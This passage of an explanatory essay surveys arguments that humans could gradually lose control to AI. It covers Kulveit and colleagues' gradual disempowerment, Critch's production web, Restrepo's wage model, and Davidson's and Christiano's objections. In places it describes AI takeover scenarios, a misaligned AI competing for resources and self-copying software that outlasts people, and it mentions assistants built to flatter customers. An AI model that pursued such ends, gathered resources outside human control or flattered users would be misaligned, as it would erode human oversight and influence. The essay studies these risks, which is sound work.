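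But the post also concedes that turning such a model into an agent takes little more than "an outer loop", a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action and carries it out. Companies have since added that loop to their best models because customers pay for it. For humans to keep a monopoly on agency, all of these companies would have to stop, or governments would have to stop them, and a single defector could end the monopoly.

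Christiano's idea of corrigibility lies between the two positions. A corrigible machine would need to know much less about human values than the one Quiter wanted, since it would only have to tell people the truth and let them change or stop it. But it would have to do so even when they have no other way of finding out that something is wrong.

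## Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose influence without any single system disobeying

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of a society even if every machine in it does what its user asks. *Cyborg Periods*, which Jan Kulveit co-wrote two years earlier, was about when people would stop being useful in each field. The later paper considers what happens to people's influence once machines can replace them in most fields.

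### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, attention and consent, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human work.

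In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work about 60 per cent. (The figures overlap because one measures spending and the other income.) The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because an employer pays her to work, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want her money. If AI did all their jobs and hers, coffee might become cheaper, but she would need another source of income to buy it.

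Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, select and pass on ideas could keep spreading such a belief after it had ruined its human followers.

Historical evidence only partly supports this argument. Slave owners depended completely on their slaves' work and treated them terribly, while modern states support pensioners who no longer work. Being needed seems to protect people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate, and pensioners still have influence through their votes and working relatives. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things, but they argue that a society that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. A society that ran on machines might survive without meeting those needs.

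### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. Spending an extra $5 billion a year on schools would eventually raise earnings, and the tax on them, by a tenth. AI then takes over most work and makes the country much richer. Revenue rises to $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it comes from taxes on people's work.

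| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Revenue from people's work | $80 billion | $15 billion |
| Extra revenue from the $5 billion for schools | $8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue lost while half the workforce strikes | 40% | 2.5% |

The state can afford the schools more easily than before, and voters may still demand them. But the schools no longer bring in enough revenue to cover their cost, and a strike that would once have forced ministers to negotiate now does them very little harm.

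The state may need fewer people for its other work too. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry that they will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons reduce that worry and make protests easier to prevent. Ministers may also ask AI systems to draft laws and explain what they mean. All of these systems do what officials asked them to do. Elections continue, but the winners mostly approve what the software recommends. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also describes this future.

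The closest existing examples are rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or other resources. Their governments tax citizens less, so they have less reason to listen to them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where living standards are fairly high. These two countries illustrate the danger better than the paper suggests, because their citizens have little say in government despite living comfortably.

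Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still needs people to do most of its work and staff its army, so its history doesn't show what would happen if a state needed people for almost nothing.

*Position* proposes that governments tax the tokens AI models process, and that they pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but the tax would also make the state more dependent on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of redistribution only shifts the burden, since people who can no longer influence the state through their work would rely on it for income.

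### How one loss could lead to others

In the example, AI companies now supply most of the state's revenue, so ministers listen to them. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on media that make it seem normal to leave decisions to AI. Voters then object less when ministers relax the rules that require a human decision, and the companies automate more. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

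*Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that this spiral starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. It cites the political damage done by social media algorithms as evidence, but this is weaker evidence than the paper implies. In experiments around the 2020 American election, changing what people saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months barely altered their political attitudes, though slower effects on a whole society are still possible.

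Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, wondered in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. The answer depends on how strong the links are. Let *k* be the further influence people lose, on average, as a result of each point they have just lost. A first loss of one point then adds up to:

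1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

The total loss is two points if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. For the loss to continue until people have no influence left, *k* must be at least 1. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *k* is above zero, but little evidence that it would reach 1.

Resistance would lower *k*. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario largely ignores such resistance. He expects workers who lose out to organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and American film and television writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

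Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation, but mostly to explain why AI would weaken them. They also expect cautious countries to fall behind, so the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. People can resist most effectively before machines can replace them, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see. The writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. If AI could have written the scripts just as well, the strike would have cost the studios much less.

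### Companies that trade only with each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already described in 2021 how competition could take control away from everyone. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. Companies automate their management and prefer to deal with other automated companies because they respond faster. Eventually the mines, factories and power stations supply one another and need nothing from people, forming what Critch calls a production web.

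His "robust agent-agnostic process" continues in much the same way no matter who carries out its parts. A company whose director insists on approving each deal loses business to one whose software approves deals instantly, so replacing the director changes little. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that the structure of the market, including its monopolies, unions and regulation, explains the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

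Even if each company's AI obeys its shareholders, many companies can together cause harm that leaves those shareholders worse off. This answers the objection that the production web should pay its profits to people and avoid poisoning them because people own the companies. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies earns $1 million from a process that does $2 million of damage, spread evenly among the owners of all 1,000. A company that stops loses $1 million and spares its own owners only $2,000 of damage. If all of them stopped, their owners would be $1 billion better off. A good AI adviser would therefore tell the owners to support a law against the process, and the outcome would depend on whether the government still listened to them.

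Critch has since estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. Kulveit and colleagues quote this personal estimate, but he does not explain in the quoted passage how he reached it.

### Why wages could hold up while labour's share disappears

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their wages as AI takes over their work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all useful work, given enough computing power, and reaches a different result. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

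He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or its price rises without limit. Bottleneck work might include producing energy, delivering goods and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, and might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

In the model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people planned deliveries, while computers made ten times as many goods every decade. Planning would hold up everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers for that too. People could still do some bottleneck work alongside computers and keep some supplementary work to themselves. If decision-making is a bottleneck, as Restrepo suggests it may be, computers will eventually make most of the decisions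 that growth depends on.

Let *Q* be the economy's computing power, *H* the computing power needed to replace all human work, and *A* the output from one unit of computing power. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck:

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

labour's share of income = *H* / (*Q* + *H*)

For example, if *A* is 1 and *H* is 100:

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
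|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stay the same because a worker still saves as much computing power as before, which could be used to produce something else. Labour's share tends to zero only because the rest of the economy keeps growing. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, but people whose skills had been scarce could still lose a lot.

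The model shows where the economy would end up but not when. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times before labour's share fell to half. That would take 16 to 23 years if capacity doubled every year, or 44 to 62 years at its average pace between 1980 and 2007. It could happen much sooner if software can do the same job with far less computing power than a brain.

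The model also leaves out land. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a worker still earns $40,000 but her rent rises from $10,000 to $30,000, she is much poorer, even if other prices stay the same.

### Whether owners keep their influence

People could still receive a large share of income even if labour's share were small. If people own all the computers, they receive all the income, whether it comes as wages or profits. Rob Wiblin raised this point when he interviewed David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it is also Davidson's main economic objection. Davidson adds that AI could invest people's money for them, and that governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves.

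This answers the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but many individuals own very little. In a hypothetical society of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage and ten people own all the capital. If total income is 100 and 60 of it goes to labour, the 90 people without capital receive 54 and the ten owners receive 46. If the economy then grows until the same wages make up only 1 per cent of income, the 90 still receive 54, but the owners receive 5,946, about 110 times as much as the 90 combined. The 90 can buy as many ordinary goods as before, but they have little chance of outbidding the owners for a house by the sea or outspending them on an election campaign.

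Davidson accepts that power could become concentrated in this way, but he doubts that everyone, including the people who run the leading companies and governments, would lose it. As a remedy, he suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new decision by the state each year.

That income would still depend on the state's willingness to protect property, as Kulveit pointed out in a reply to Davidson. Another reply argued that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If Restrepo is right that people could still earn decent wages, they would keep some protection against such a loss. Picking the right investments is also hard when technology changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy,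 which started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs.

Votes do not depend on work either, since unemployed and retired people have the same vote as everyone else. Kulveit doubts that such formal power will keep its effect. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer decides what the taxes are or how to spend them. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. This makes the example less useful for Kulveit, whose argument was meant to work without a violent takeover. It still shows that an office can keep its name and ceremonies long after it has lost its power.

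Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy, which most people do not regret. But aristocrats lost power to other people, and their children could join the new elite. The comparison works only if AI systems would use their power for something worthwhile.

### Whether aligned assistants would prevent it

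Davidson thinks truthful AI assistants would warn people that they were losing control. Even if most people could do nothing about it, he expects that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could agree on limits, because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

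Kulveit replied that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution rather than the people in charge of it. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals. They might, but in most democracies an official would be breaking the law if he ordered a ministry's software to put his wishes ahead of the ministry's rules.

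Another of the paper's co-authors gave two reasons why leaders might ignore a warning. Leaders may not agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperation, and some may accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves everything to their AI. Climate change shows that clear warnings do not always lead to enough action, though leaders who expected to lose power within a few years would have a stronger reason to act.

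Part of this disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without gross errors. He agrees that the problem would disappear if AI systems carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, the ideal that Quiter hoped to approximate. An AI that meets only Kulveit's standard could write an excellent advertisement for a harmful product because its owner asked for one.

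Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, has a more general argument that people with aligned AI could keep their influence. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with other aims controls the remaining 1 per cent. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part as the AI uses its own. On average, they should then end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Christiano calls the premise that people can copy the AI this way the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof in game theory that in certain games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. People would need aligned AI to do this, because otherwise the opposing AI could outthink them in ways they could not copy.

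People who copy a machine's strategy may still gain resources more slowly than the machine, because they spend money on living and may want to understand what their AI is doing before it acts. Suppose the machine's resources grow 5 per cent a year faster than people's. People's share would fall from 99 per cent to 90 per cent in 50 years, 43 per cent in 100 years and less than 1 per cent in 200. People also can't copy some of the machine's advantages at all. For example, software that keeps copies of itself in ten countries can survive a war that destroys some of them, but a person killed in the war can't be restored from a backup.

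An owner can avoid the cost of checking by letting her AI invest without oversight, as Davidson suggests. She may then keep her share of the world's wealth, but she gives up nearly all the decisions about how to earn it. Christiano's argument therefore gives little reason to expect that people will stay in the loop. But if it is right, leaving the loop matters less than it seems, because people could still decide what to do with the proceeds. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake.

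Duvenaud replies that competition can cause a race to the bottom even if everybody's assistant is perfectly loyal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how that race could begin before anyone competes with an autonomous agent. People will first compete with other people who use AI, who may win even if their work no longer reflects their own values. A journalist might let an assistant make her articles angrier than she would like because angry articles get more readers. Her colleagues then have to do the same, although each is free to switch the assistant off.

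Like Davidson, Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they doubt that delegates would be enough. A person whose delegate runs on a cheap model would have to negotiate with a company or government that can afford thousands of copies of a better one.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the argument himself. In his version, about 20 companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies stop offering ones that tell unwelcome truths. People come to believe that it is fine for AI to replace them. Rival countries cannot agree to stop, because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a promise. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He also thought that a gradual problem would give people time to study it and respond. That is a good reason to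 expect many warnings, but people would have to act on them before they could no longer strike, vote or withhold taxes effectively.

### What would count as evidence

The main cause in Kulveit and colleagues' argument has barely begun to operate. They note that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A fall in that share would be consistent with their argument but would not confirm it, since Restrepo's model predicts the same fall and does not cover political power. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend unsupervised, and how much of the most popular media AI produces. These measures would show how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back.

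*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes that ability part of its definition. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and no longer have any realistic way to restore it. The most useful evidence would therefore show what happens when people try to change course:

| What to watch | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| States that come to rely on taxes from AI | They cut services or restrict voting, even though they are richer | They treat citizens as well as before |
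| Ownership of AI companies | A few people own more and more of them | Most people own a useful share |
| Voters who reject an AI system in government | The government keeps it because nothing works without it | The government removes it and services continue |
| Countries that limit automation | They fall behind and drop the limits | They keep both the limits and their prosperity |
| Leaders whose assistants warn them of a shared danger | They ignore the warnings or fail to agree | They agree on limits and keep to them |

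Cases from several countries would be more convincing than a case from one, because a government can cut services or restrict voting for reasons unrelated to AI. The early stages would also be easy to misread, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become richer while they lose influence.

A government can find out before a crisis whether it could still manage without an AI system. For example, it could switch off the AI in one tax office for a month each year and see whether the staff can still collect taxes.
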